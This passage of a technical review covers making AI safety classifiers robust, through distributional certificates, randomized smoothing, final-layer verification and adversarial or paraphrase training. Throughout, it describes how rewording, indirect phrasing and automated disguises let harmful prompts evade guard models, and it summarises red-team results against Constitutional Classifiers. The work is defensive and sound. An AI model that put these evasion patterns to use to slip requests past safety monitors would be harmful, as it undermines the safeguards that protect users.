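A developer who has settled on a distance may want more than good results against known attacks. Sinha and colleagues offer a certificate, which is an upper limit on the average loss under every distribution within a chosen distance of the true one. If the $n$ training examples are independent draws from a true distribution $P_0$, then with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

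$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[L(\theta,z)\big]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta,z_i)+\epsilon_n(t).$$

The first two terms are the dual bound used in training, where $\gamma$ is the penalty on transport and $\phi_\gamma$ is the value of the worst altered version of an example. The third term accounts for the training set being only a sample. The inequality holds for every radius $\rho$ at once. With $\gamma=2$ and an average $\phi_\gamma$ of 0.03, the bound without the third term is 0.07 at $\rho=0.02$ and 0.43 at $\rho=0.2$. The bound is tightest when $\rho$ equals the average transport cost of the adversary's changes to the training set.

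The third term is a problem for large models. Under the assumptions Sinha and colleagues use to make it concrete, it grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to training examples. For a guard model with 8 billion parameters and a million training examples, that square root is about 89, which is far too large for a useful bound on a loss that is usually below 1. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be too large for security-critical uses, and they left the third term out when they plotted their certificates. A developer can avoid this term by applying the dual to a separate test set, but the result then covers only altered versions of those test messages.

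The certificate covers reworded requests in practice only if four conditions hold. Future messages must come from a distribution inside the ball, though attackers have no reason to stay within it. Rewrites inside the ball must keep their labels, which many text distances fail to ensure. The search for the worst alteration must give a true upper bound on $\phi_\gamma$. Finally, the loss must track the errors that the operator cares about.

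### Finding an attack and bounding the worst one

Gradient ascent alters an input in repeated small steps that raise the loss. The resulting input is all an attacker needs, and it is often enough for training. But its loss may be lower than the true maximum, so it can't be used as a certificate, which requires a value at least as high as that maximum.

Suppose the search starts from a prompt and climbs to a nearby peak, where the loss minus the transport penalty is 0.5. A higher peak farther away has a value of 2.0. If $\gamma\rho=0.2$ and this is the only example, the developer would report a dual bound of 0.7 when the correct one is 2.2. Running the search longer would not help, because it has already reached the top of the lower peak.

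The smoothness condition $\gamma>L_{zz}$ removes this problem by ensuring that there is only one peak. It also limits how far below the peak the search can have stopped. If $g$ is the slope at the stopping point, the remaining gap is at most

$$\frac{\|g\|^2}{2(\gamma-L_{zz})}.$$

With $\gamma=4$, $L_{zz}=2$ and a slope of 0.1, the gap is at most 0.0025, so adding 0.0025 to the value found gives a valid upper bound. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking the condition by computing the curvature of the loss at each training example. They call this check approximate, since the loss could curve more sharply at another point the adversary can reach.

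*Concave Certificates* (2026) compares two ways to avoid the search. A Lipschitz certificate uses a constant $K$ that limits how much the loss can change per unit of distance. For a $W_1$ ball of radius $\rho$, the worst-case loss is then at most the ordinary loss plus $K\rho$. This is a true upper bound, but it is useless if $K$ is enormous, as it may well be for a deep language model. A gradient certificate replaces $K$ with the slope of the loss at the data, as Bai and colleagues did in their approximation for small radii. This gives a smaller number, but the worst-case loss can exceed it. If a classifier is very confident about every training prompt, the slopes at those prompts are near zero, so the gradient certificate would predict almost no increase in loss even if the loss rises steeply a short distance away.

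The gap between an attack and a bound can be large. Le and colleagues tested a network that classified 84.59% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under the transport attack of Bai and colleagues, with the root-mean-square change limited to 8/255, its accuracy was 46.71%. Le and colleagues then collected several altered versions of each image, moved each version as close to the original as they could while keeping it misclassified, and used a linear program to divide the allowed change among the images. The same network's accuracy fell to 31.42%. It fell to 25.19% when they also generated the altered versions with their own search, which looks for the nearest misclassified version of each image. Even 25.19% is only an upper limit on the network's worst-case accuracy, because a better search might find more errors.

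### Low loss and few errors

The certificate limits a loss, but an operator wants to limit missed harmful requests and false alarms. Le and colleagues identified the losses that always rank classifiers in the same order by worst-case loss as by worst-case error rate, whatever the data and the radius. The only such losses are the error count multiplied by a positive constant, with or without a fixed amount added for each label. Cross-entropy isn't one of them because it varies among correct decisions. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both correctly flag a harmful prompt, but their losses are 0.67 and 0.01.

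Their second theorem shows how serious the disagreement can be. The proof compares a classifier that gives every text the same score with one that is right everywhere except at a single bad point. Suppose there is one harmful training prompt, the transport distance has order 1, and the radius is 0.3. The bad point is a rewrite of that prompt at a distance of about 0.316, so the adversary can move 95% of the probability there.

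| Classifier | Score on the rewrite | Score on all other texts | Worst-case error rate | Worst-case cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score everywhere | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0% | 0.673 |
| One bad point | 0.499 | 0.999 | 95% | 0.660 |

Training on the worst-case cross-entropy would choose the second classifier, which the adversary can make wrong 95% of the time, over one it can never make wrong. By the theorem, such pairs exist for every positive radius and every order of the distance, and the second classifier's error rate can be as close to 100% as desired. The theorem also holds for several other common losses, including the hinge loss.

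This makes worst-case cross-entropy unreliable for comparing classifiers, but a low enough value still limits errors. At a threshold of 0.5, every error has a cross-entropy of at least $\log 2\approx0.693$, so

$$\text{worst-case error rate}\;\le\;\frac{\text{worst-case cross-entropy}}{\log 2}.$$

A certified loss of 0.07 therefore guarantees an error rate of at most about 10%, and a certified loss of 0.43 guarantees at most 62%. The second classifier in the table could not have obtained a certificate of 0.07. The guarantee weakens if the operator raises the threshold to avoid false alarms. At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier misses a harmful prompt that it scores at 0.89, even though the loss on that prompt is only 0.117. A certified loss of 0.07 then guarantees only that the miss rate is at most about 66%.

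Le and colleagues also looked for the disagreement in trained networks. They compared the CIFAR-10 network from their attack tests with eight others, using the same altered images to estimate each network's worst-case error and worst-case cross-entropy. On the full test set, one of the eight had lower worst-case error but higher worst-case cross-entropy than the first network at all three orders they tried.

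For each of the eight pairs, they also found an image that produced an extreme reversal. One network misclassified the unaltered image but had a lower worst-case cross-entropy than the other network, which classified the image and all of its altered versions correctly. They selected these images to show that the reversal can happen, so the result does not indicate how common it is.

A safety classifier with two labels is less exposed to this extreme case. With ten categories, a correct answer can have a loss close to $\log 10\approx2.3$ if the network spreads its probability nearly evenly, while a wrong answer can have a loss as low as 0.693. With two labels and a threshold of 0.5, every correct decision has a lower loss than every error, so the order can reverse only in an average over several texts, as in the table. Le and colleagues recommend using a smooth loss to search for altered examples,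 then counting errors when deciding how the adversary should allocate its budget. A developer choosing between two robust classifiers can do the same with little extra work.

### Choosing a radius from the sample size

Sinha and colleagues' certificate accounts for sampling error by adding $\epsilon_n$. An older approach makes the ball around the training set large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability, in which case the worst-case loss in the ball is at least the true loss. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) notes that this guarantee deteriorates exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

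The reason is that a sample leaves large gaps in a space with many dimensions. Halving the typical gap between points takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a plane, and $2^d$ times as many in $d$ dimensions. The necessary radius therefore shrinks only at the slow rate mentioned earlier for transport balls, $n^{-1/d}$. BERT represents a text with 768 numbers, and for a million examples the factor is

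$$1{,}000{,}000^{-1/768}\approx0.98.$$

A billion examples would only bring it down to 0.97. To halve the radius, a developer would need about $10^{231}$ times as much data.

Newer guarantees do not require the ball to contain the true distribution. The $W_1$ distance between two distributions is the largest difference between a function's averages under them, over all functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance. In many dimensions, this family is so flexible that the gaps in any realistic sample will noticeably distort the average of some function in it. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, give this as the reason standard statistical theory generally fails for optimal transport outside low dimensions. But a classifier's loss comes from a particular model, so it is enough to control sampling error for the losses that model can produce.

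According to *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024), the radius in newer results is generally proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, whatever the dimension. For a million examples, that factor is 0.001, compared with 0.98 for the older approach. A related method uses the smallest ball containing at least one distribution for which the best model is the same as for the true distribution, even if the true distribution lies outside the ball.

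Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, study the fixed radius that defense against attackers requires, and ask how well the training data estimate the best achievable worst-case loss. Let $V$ be this loss for the true distribution and $V_n$ the same quantity for the training set. For any margin $a>0$,

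$$P\big(V-V_n\ge 2D_n+a\big)\;\le\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{2a^2n}{\beta^2}\right),$$

and the same limit applies to errors in the other direction. Here $\beta$ is an upper bound on the loss, and $D_n$ measures how many different patterns of loss the model can produce. With 20,000 examples, $\beta=5$ and $a=0.05$, the probability is at most 1.8%. Their results also cover adversaries that both move and reweight the examples.

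These guarantees require the loss to have an upper bound, which cross-entropy lacks unless the developer stops scores from getting too close to 0 or 1. The loss must also change by a limited amount when the input moves by a given distance. $D_n$ shrinks as the data grow only if the model is simple enough for the amount of data, so for a guard model with billions of parameters it may be the largest part of the bound. In the newer guarantees, the difficulty comes from the complexity of the model rather than the dimension of the text vectors.

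Kim and Kwon work out how a measured adversarial risk varies from sample to sample, which could let a developer attach a margin of error to it. They study an idealized problem in which the classifier can be any function and the loss is one minus the probability it gives to the correct label. Their limit theorems require the problem's dual solution to be unique, which they prove for two classes when each class's data are spread continuously over a connected region. Text does not meet that condition, because the vectors of different texts have gaps between them.

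Liu and colleagues find that a developer who wants to guarantee robustness on test data to changes of size $\varepsilon$ typically has to train the classifier to withstand larger changes, of size $\varepsilon+\sigma$. Choosing this training radius by cross-validation does not ensure that it is large enough, because cross-validation selects for the lowest average loss on held-out data, not for a reliable upper bound on the loss. In a numerical experiment, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) separately reports the radius that cross-validation selects and the smallest radius at which the robust training loss stays above the test loss in 95% of trials.

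### Verifying only the final layer

All of these guarantees are hard to compute for a real guard model. Methods that track every possible input through a language model's layers accumulate error, which often makes the final bounds too loose to be useful. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) avoid this by verifying only the final layer of three toxicity classifiers, which they trained from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier's earlier layers turn a text into a vector $h$, and the final layer computes the score $\sigma(w^\top h+b)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

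To define what the classifier should catch, they ran 10,000 harmful texts through each model and drew a box around the resulting vectors, rotated to fit them tightly. The final layer is simple enough to find the lowest score in the box exactly. If coordinate $i$ runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the lowest value before applying $\sigma$ is

$$\sum_i \min(w_il_i,\;w_iu_i)+b.$$

If the score at this corner is above the threshold, every vector in the box is safe. Otherwise the corner is a counterexample. The tests used either a single box for each classifier or a set of smaller boxes around clusters of similar vectors. Every configuration contained a counterexample at both thresholds tested.

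A counterexample of this kind may not correspond to any text. Suppose two harmful texts have the vectors $(0.5,0)$ and $(2,1.5)$, and the final layer computes $2h_1-h_2$. Their scores are 0.73 and 0.92, so a threshold of 0.5 catches both. The box around them also contains the corner $(0.5,1.5)$, which scores 0.38, but there may be no text with that vector. In a box with thousands of dimensions, the worst corner combines the least favorable value of every coordinate and may be far from the vector of any real text. Kezins and colleagues cannot check this, because they have no way to turn a vector back into a text.

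The failures are real, because some of the harmful texts used to build the boxes already scored below the threshold. But this also makes the box test less informative. A box drawn around all the texts must contain a counterexample if the classifier misses any of them, and a developer could find that counterexample by running the classifier on the texts. The smaller boxes can leave out isolated texts, so their results were less certain in advance.

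Their second method replaces the box with a Gaussian mixture, a combination of bell-shaped clouds fitted to the vectors. Since the final layer takes a weighted sum, each cloud gives a bell curve of values before $\sigma$ is applied, and the share above the threshold is easy to calculate. A score threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a value of 0, so if a cloud's values have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, about 69% of the cloud lies above the threshold. Averaging over the clouds gives the coverage. The table compares coverage with the classifiers' actual performance at the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms.

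| Classifier | Threshold | Caught out of 100 harmful test texts | Coverage of the fitted distribution | Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 90% | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 | 80% | 0.003 |
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 55% | 0.070 |

Coverage describes the fitted clouds, and it can differ a lot from the share of harmful texts a classifier catches. BERT and GPT-2 caught almost the same number of test texts, but their coverage differed by 35 percentage points. The researchers modeled BERT's vectors with one cloud, and a poor fit probably explains its result. For Llama-3.1-8B, they had too few texts to estimate correlations between coordinates, so they had to ignore them.

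A classifier with 100% coverage can still miss harmful texts. When Kezins and colleagues lowered BERT's threshold to 0.13, its coverage rose to 100%, but at least one harmful text scored only 0.070, too low to be flagged. At that threshold BERT also flagged 59 of 100 harmless test texts. Llama-3.1-8B caught all 100 harmful test texts but gave another text from the same collection a score of 0.003, which shows the limits of such a small test.

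The larger gap is that the method skips the layers that turn a prompt into its final vector, so the certificate doesn't limit how far rewording the prompt can move that vector. Even if a classifier passed the box test, a light paraphrase might produce a vector outside the box. This would probably happen often for Llama-3.1-8B, because a single box built from 9,900 harmful texts contained only 23% of the held-out harmful texts.

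### Guarantees by randomly changing words

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for the whole classifier and for actual texts. The system makes many copies of a message, randomly changes some words in each, and averages the classifier's outputs. An attacker who alters a few words affects only some copies, so they cannot overturn a large enough majority.

The calculation is simplest when the random change is to blank out words. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, analyze a version that replaces each token with a blank with probability $\beta$. If an attacker changes $k$ tokens, a copy gives no sign of the attack when all $k$ are blank, which happens with probability $\beta^k$. If the average harm score over the copies was $p$ before the attack, then afterwards it is at least

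$$p-(1-\beta^k).$$

Suppose $p=0.95$ and the threshold is 0.5. With $\beta=0.9$, the guarantee covers any five changed tokens, because the score stays above 0.54. With six, the score could fall to 0.48. But the classifier would have to recognize the harm with nine out of ten tokens missing, which is unrealistic for most requests. With $\beta=0.5$, the harm is easier to recognize, but the guarantee does not cover even one changed token.

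Replacing tokens with random ones instead of blanks gives a guarantee at least as strong for the same average score. Chen, Wei and colleagues used this method with GPT-4o as the safety detector and certified harmful requests against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. The average was 6.41 with Llama-3-8B as the detector and an attacker who could change only tokens in a fixed region added to the request.

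These numbers are small, but they hold against every attack within the limit. Testing with attacks can make a defense look much more robust. When Chen, Wei and colleagues let a strong attack add 20 tokens to a request, randomized defenses still appeared more than 60% robust. They consider this result misleading, because 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. The randomness had probably made successful attacks harder to find without making them rare.

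*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces words with synonyms to make the altered copies more natural. It also discards copies whose meaning seems to have changed, which makes the majority larger. With 1,000 copies of each text and GPT-3.5 as the classifier, the average certified radius was 1.58 words for film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for math problems. An earlier method that used blanks achieved 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80.

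The synonym version needs stronger assumptions because a synonym depends on the word it replaces, whereas a blank removes all trace of the attacker's word. The proof assumes that the original and attacked texts become identical whenever the system replaces all the words that differ between them, which need not be true of synonyms. The bound also includes a factor between 0 and 1 for the stability of the replacements, and using any value below 1 requires evidence that no attack can make them less stable. The radius counts changes to the text that remains after a language model has removed the less important words. Changing one word in the full message might alter which words the model keeps, so the radii may be too large.

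Even if the guarantee holds as stated, a radius of one to four words does not cover many ordinary paraphrases, such as the seven-word rewording of "How do I hurt my brother?" A detector certified to flag that question after any one-word change must also flag the harmless question "How do I help my brother?"

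## Training safety classifiers on paraphrases and adversarial rewrites

Searches found no study that trains a harmful-content or jailbreak classifier against a Wasserstein ball, so the evidence is indirect. Bai and colleagues trained on images against a transport adversary, and Michel and colleagues trained toxicity classifiers against an adversary that only reweights examples. Researchers have instead trained safety classifiers on reworded messages, which approximates parts of the robust objective. The full objective needs a set of permitted rewrites for each message, a correct label for every rewrite, an adversary that picks the rewrite with the highest loss, and a transport budget that the adversary can distribute unevenly across messages. None of these rewording methods has a transport budget, and they differ in how much of the rest they include.

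### A Wasserstein distance used for domain adaptation

OpenAI did use a Wasserstein distance to train a moderation classifier in 2022, but for a different purpose. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, had plenty of labeled public texts, such as tweets and Wikipedia comments. The classifier had to work on the messages that OpenAI's customers sent, which were usually much longer. So they trained it to represent both kinds of text with similar vectors, in the hope that lessons from the public texts would carry over:

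$$\min_{\theta_z,\theta_c}\Big\{\mathcal L_c+\lambda\max_{\theta_d}\Big|\mathbb E_{x\sim D_s}\big[f_d(f_z(x))\big]-\mathbb E_{x\sim D_t}\big[f_d(f_z(x))\big]\Big|\Big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal L_c$ is the ordinary classification loss, $f_z(x)$ is the vector for text $x$, $D_s$ is the set of public texts, and $D_t$ is the set of customers' messages. The critic $f_d$ is a small network that assigns each vector a number and is trained to make the average for $D_s$ differ as much as possible from the average for $D_t$. Markov and colleagues kept the critic's weights between −0.01 and 0.01, which limits how quickly its output can change. The largest difference is then roughly proportional to the $W_1$ distance between the two sets of vectors.

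This formula has a maximum inside a minimum, like the robust objective, but its maximum only measures the distance between two fixed collections of real messages, which training is meant to shrink. No adversary rewrites the messages, and the classifier never trains on a worst case.

The table shows performance on customers' messages without and with this method, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Labeled training data | Self-harm | Hateful content |
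|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public texts | 0.063 → 0.281 | 0.417 → 0.491 |
| The same, plus 69,000 synthetic texts | 0.086 → 0.296 | 0.551 → 0.476 |
| The same, plus 60,000 customers' messages | 0.621 → 0.632 | 0.843 → 0.818 |

The method made the classifier much better on self-harm content when the classifier had no labeled messages from customers. Once it had 60,000 of them, the method added almost nothing, and it made the classifier slightly worse on hateful content.

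### Making paraphrases agree

Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models on sets of paraphrases. They started with a language model's responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minority groups. They used Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, to paraphrase each response and then to filter out the paraphrases it classified as having a different meaning.

Their main measure is the label flip rate, the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict at a threshold of 0.5. This is a worst-case measure of how often an adversary free to pick any paraphrase in the set could change the verdict, so it depends on the size of the set. If each paraphrase has an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, a set of ten gives a flip rate of about 40%. A flip is also not always an error, since it can correct a wrong verdict.

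Pinneri and Louizos tested a larger and a smaller version of three guard models: Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. A high score means that the model rates a response as safe. They calculated flip rates separately for responses that originally scored at most 0.25 (confidently unsafe), at least 0.75 (confidently safe) or in between (ambiguous). Before training, fewer than 1% of the confidently safe responses flipped in any model, but 36% to 75% of the confidently unsafe ones did, so rewording could often get a confidently flagged response past the guard. Rates such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that the confidently unsafe group contained few responses, which would make its flip rates imprecise.

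The training uses no human labels. For each set of $n$ paraphrases with scores $p_i$, it computes a single target $\hat p$ and moves every score toward it:

$$\mathcal L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|p_i-\hat p|.$$

Training a guard toward the average score across versions of a response can teach it to pass harmful text. Suppose five versions of a harmful response have safety scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, and the guard flags the three lowest. The average is 0.52, so training toward it would teach the guard to pass all five. The flip rate for this response would then be zero, because the guard would miss every version.

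Pinneri and Louizos instead use a target that depends on how lopsided the scores are. They convert each score to log-odds, $z_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$, and compute a measure of skewness from the quartiles $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$:

$$B=\frac{Q_1+Q_3-2Q_2}{Q_3-Q_1}.$$

If $B$ is clearly positive, meaning the guard scores a few paraphrases as much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile of the scores. In the example, $B$ is about 0.6 and the target is 0.3, so the guard learns to flag all five versions. If $B$ is clearly negative, the target is the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th.

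Averaging caused the same problem in the experiments. In the larger models, training toward the average left a flip rate of 13.8% among ambiguous responses, compared with 28.7% for the skew-aware target. But it also raised safety scores so much that some models no longer rated any response confidently unsafe, so no flip rate could be calculated for that range. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a separate set of human-labeled responses, fell by 0.7% with the average and rose by 2.75% with the skew-aware target. Training toward the median also reduced accuracy.

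The table shows results for the skew-aware target before and after training, in percent. The last column covers paraphrases in styles not used in training: Shakespearean English, legal jargon, melodrama and pirate talk.

| Guard model | Average flip rate | Accuracy on BeaverTails | Flip rate in unseen styles, confidently safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5 → 24.7 | 72.5 → 74.5 | 6.5 → 10.0 |
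| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9 → 18.2 | 68.7 → 72.0 | 13.3 → 17.0 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9 → 9.1 | 80.8 → 82.9 | 18.90 → 26.85 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4 → 15.2 | 79.9 → 79.8 | 49.4 → 30.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8 → 15.7 | 47.7 → 49.1 | 9.7 → 4.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0 → 6.5 | 48.0 → 49.1 | 11.5 → 10.2 |

Pinneri and Louizos summarize these results by saying that variability fell by about 58% and accuracy rose by about 2.5%. Both figures are averages of relative changes. In percentage points, accuracy rose by an average of 1.6. ShieldGemma still misjudged more than half of the responses.

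The 58% needs some caution because the average flip rate gives the three score ranges equal weight, however many responses each contains. The average can therefore fall when responses move between ranges, even if no verdict changes. For example, temperature scaling, a standard way to make a model less overconfident, divides the log-odds by a constant, so it can't change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5. Yet it cut ShieldGemma's flip rate among ambiguous responses from 50% to 3% by moving responses from one range to another. Training also moves responses between ranges, which may explain part of the 58%, but not all of it, because the changes in accuracy show that verdicts changed too.

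The paraphrase filter is another weakness. Pinneri and Louizos report that Qwen had over 90% precision on pairs of very similar sentences. Their appendix gives 64% at the similarity level they used in practice, so about a third of the pairs it accepted did not count as equivalent. Raising the required confidence brought precision above 90%, but the filter then found only 6.5% of the true paraphrases. Some of the recorded flips may therefore have been correct responses to a change of meaning, in which case training would have taught the guards to ignore those changes.

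On unseen styles, flip rates among confidently unsafe responses fell in all six models. Before training, Llama Guard 3 8B gave a safety score of 0.26 to a response that called for keeping mentally disabled people out of society, but 0.94 to a Shakespearean version of it. After training, the scores were 0.09 and 0.41, so the guard flagged both. Among confidently safe responses, however, flip rates rose in three of the six models. When such a response is harmless, a flip is a false alarm, so training made some guards more likely to flag a response for its odd style. For Granite Guardian 8B, the average flip rate across all three ranges also rose, from 36.0% to 38.5%.

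The method keeps the set of rewrites from the robust objective but drops the labels and the search for the worst case. Without labels, it has to rely on the guard's existing scores. If five versions of a harmful response score 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for safety, $B$ is negative and the target is 0.7. Training then teaches the guard to pass the versions scored 0.1 and 0.2, which it used to catch. Robust training would use the harmful label and train the guard on the worst case, the version scored 0.8.

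Training a model to score ordinary paraphrases alike may also give little protection against an attacker who searches for wording that fools it. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this kind of training on models that rank search results or score the quality of chatbot answers. They attacked the models with searches of up to 512 steps that tried 256 edited texts at each step, and by inserting unrelated sentences into a text. Paraphrase training improved robustness so little that they left it out of their combined method, which trained on several kinds of altered text and embedding. These models do not detect harm, so the result may not carry over to guards. But Pinneri and Louizos also focused on natural variation in wording and did not test their method against deliberate attacks.

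### Labeled rewrites that vary one feature

A developer who knows a request's correct label can use it for every rewrite of that request. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, did this while varying only how openly a request states its aim. He produced indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests. Language models and two people checked that the three versions of each request had the same intent.

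The guards relied heavily on bluntness. With thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless chatbot prompts, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests and 15% of the indirect ones. The language model Gemma-4-31B had the same weakness, answering 12 of the requests when they were blunt and 340 when they were indirect. Of the 344 requests that Gemma refused when blunt but answered in a softer version, 297 received an answer that two automated graders both rated harmful as a response to the original request, which suggests that the softer versions were not simply milder requests.

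An experiment on another guard, Qwen3Guard, supports the idea that wording itself affects the verdict. Karne measured the average difference in the guard's internal activity between indirect and blunt versions of a request. He then added this difference to the guard's activity as it processed indirect requests. The share it flagged rose from 26% to 100%, although the text was unchanged. A difference measured only on harmless requests worked nearly as well, so the guard was reacting to bluntness even where there was no harm.

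Karne then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on all three versions of each harmful request, all labeled unsafe. He measured recall on held-out requests that Gemma would have answered, since a guard matters most when the model behind it doesn't refuse. Recall rose from 24% to 98%. Training on the same data without the rewrites raised it to only 42%, so most of the gain came from the rewrites.

The trained guard also flagged more harmless text, because it had seen indirect wording only in harmful requests. Adding indirect, direct and blunt versions of harmless requests removed the false alarms on indirect phrasing. With rewrites of both harmful and harmless requests, recall was 89%, and the improvement carried over to benchmarks not used in training. Adding ordinary difficult examples, which are harmless prompts that sound harmful, worked worse. The guard learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign of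 harmlessness and lost its gains on the outside benchmarks.

This training keeps the rewrites and their labels but has no adversary, so it trains the guard on every version equally often, regardless of which is hardest to classify. That is a reasonable simplification when each request has three versions and the developer already knows which feature causes the guard's errors. But it gives no reason to expect the guard to be robust to changes in other features.

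### Searching for rewrites that fool the current classifier

DARWIN-Guard comes closest to the robust objective because it searches for new rewrites as the classifier changes. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, started from Qwen3Guard and trained it on harmful prompts from one public dataset and harmless prompts from another. For each prompt $x$ with label $y$, an automated attacker tries to disguise the prompt so that the current guard misclassifies it, while keeping the original intent. It stops at the first disguise that works, or uses its last attempt if none does. Training then minimizes

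$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[L(\theta,\tilde x,y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big],$$

where $\tilde x$ is the disguised prompt, $L$ is cross-entropy, and $\lambda$ is 1. The second term keeps the guard accurate on undisguised prompts.

The first term only loosely approximates the inner maximum. Suppose one disguise lowers a harmful prompt's score to 0.45, for a loss of 0.8, and another would lower it to 0.05, for a loss of 3.0. If the attacker tries the weaker disguise first, it stops there, and the guard never trains on the stronger one. The method also has no transport cost, so it doesn't penalize a disguise that keeps the intent, however different the wording looks. The loss is a plain average over prompts, without the extra weight on the hardest ones that Zhang and colleagues added for language models.

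DARWIN-Guard caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks. The best of the six other guards caught 89.0%, and Qwen3Guard caught 84.7%. The average counts each benchmark equally, and S-Eval, where the share caught rose from 52% to 90%, accounts for about two-fifths of the gain over Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard already caught more than 98% on HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which left little room to improve.

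Qi and colleagues also trained variants with the same amount of data and number of attempts:

| Training | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of prompts, disguised in advance by the final attacker | 89.6% |
| New disguises against the current guard, attacker fixed at 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| New disguises against the current guard, attacker fixed at 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Attacker gains strategies but ignores feedback from the current guard | 91.7% |
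| Full method | 95.0% |

The first and third rows use an attacker with the same 200 strategies, so the 2.9-point difference between them measures the benefit of searching against the guard as it changes. Letting the attacker develop along with the guard added another 2.5 points. A fixed set of disguised prompts still produced nearly half of the improvement over Qwen3Guard, and it is simpler to use because the developer can prepare it once.

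These are averages on fixed benchmarks, whose prompts were not written to defeat DARWIN-Guard. In a harder test, Qi and colleagues attacked the guard with types of disguise they had excluded from its training. The attack success rate fell from 54% early in training to 26% at the end. With an attacker that kept the same 50 strategies throughout training, the rate was still 49% at the end.

The harmless training prompts kept DARWIN-Guard from blocking many more harmless requests. It allowed 98.8% of the everyday questions in PIQA and 80.0% of the prompts in JBB-Benign, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones. When Qi and colleagues stopped disguising the harmless training prompts, these figures fell to 81.5% and 59.0%, probably because the guard had learned to treat any disguise as a sign of harm. When they removed the harmless prompts altogether, the figures fell to 58.2% and 25.0%. Both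 changes raised recall on harmful prompts, so a developer who looked only at recall would have chosen a guard that blocks three-quarters of JBB-Benign. Looking only at the flip rate would similarly have led a developer to choose Pinneri and Louizos's averaging method.

The attacker can also be a trained model. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) describes a generator that learns to write examples in other languages that the classifier mislabels, while the classifier trains on its previous mistakes. The generator replaces the search for the worst rewrite of each message.

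### Widening the training data of deployed classifiers

Anthropic used a broad range of rewrites without searching for the worst one. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of rules describing which content to block and which to allow. A language model wrote prompts and answers for each category on the list. The researchers then translated and paraphrased the prompts and answers, wrapped them in known jailbreaks, and combined these changes.

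In terms of the robust objective, this approach gives each message a large set of labeled rewrites and trains on a sample of them. The classifier trains on easy and hard rewrites in whatever proportion the developers generate them. An early prototype also trained on attacks written by a language model, a step toward training against an adversary. Sharma and colleagues left this data out of a later version because its supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the harmful ones.

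Sharma and colleagues tested the prototype with an estimated 183 active participants, who spent more than 3,000 hours trying to extract answers to ten dangerous scientific questions. No participant's report answered all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it undeployable. One of the two main strategies in the most successful reports was to reword a harmful question until it looked innocent, even though the training data included paraphrases. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the resulting answers were less useful than their grades suggest.

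The later version, which covered chemical weapons, was much more practical. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the language model. In an automated test using jailbreaks altered in ways absent from the classifiers' training data, the guarded model refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. However, the long human test used the prototype rather than this version. An improved classifier for the prototype's original subject refused about 1.74% of traffic and resisted a sample of the participants' saved attacks better than the prototype had, but nobody had a chance to adapt their attacks to it.

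Sharma and colleagues also varied the training data. Using more kinds of rewriting generally increased the share of attacks caught at a fixed false positive rate. Training on examples from the harmless categories raised robustness by more than 40%. These examples lower the scores of harmless messages, so the developer can lower the threshold and catch more attacks without causing more false alarms.

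Generated data can also make a classifier worse. Markov and colleagues added a set of generated texts twice the size of their labeled dataset, and assumed that each text matched the label specified in its prompt. Performance fell, probably because many of the labels were wrong. Sharma and colleagues, who had better language models, filtered out refusals and irrelevant answers before training, a step they describe as crucial.

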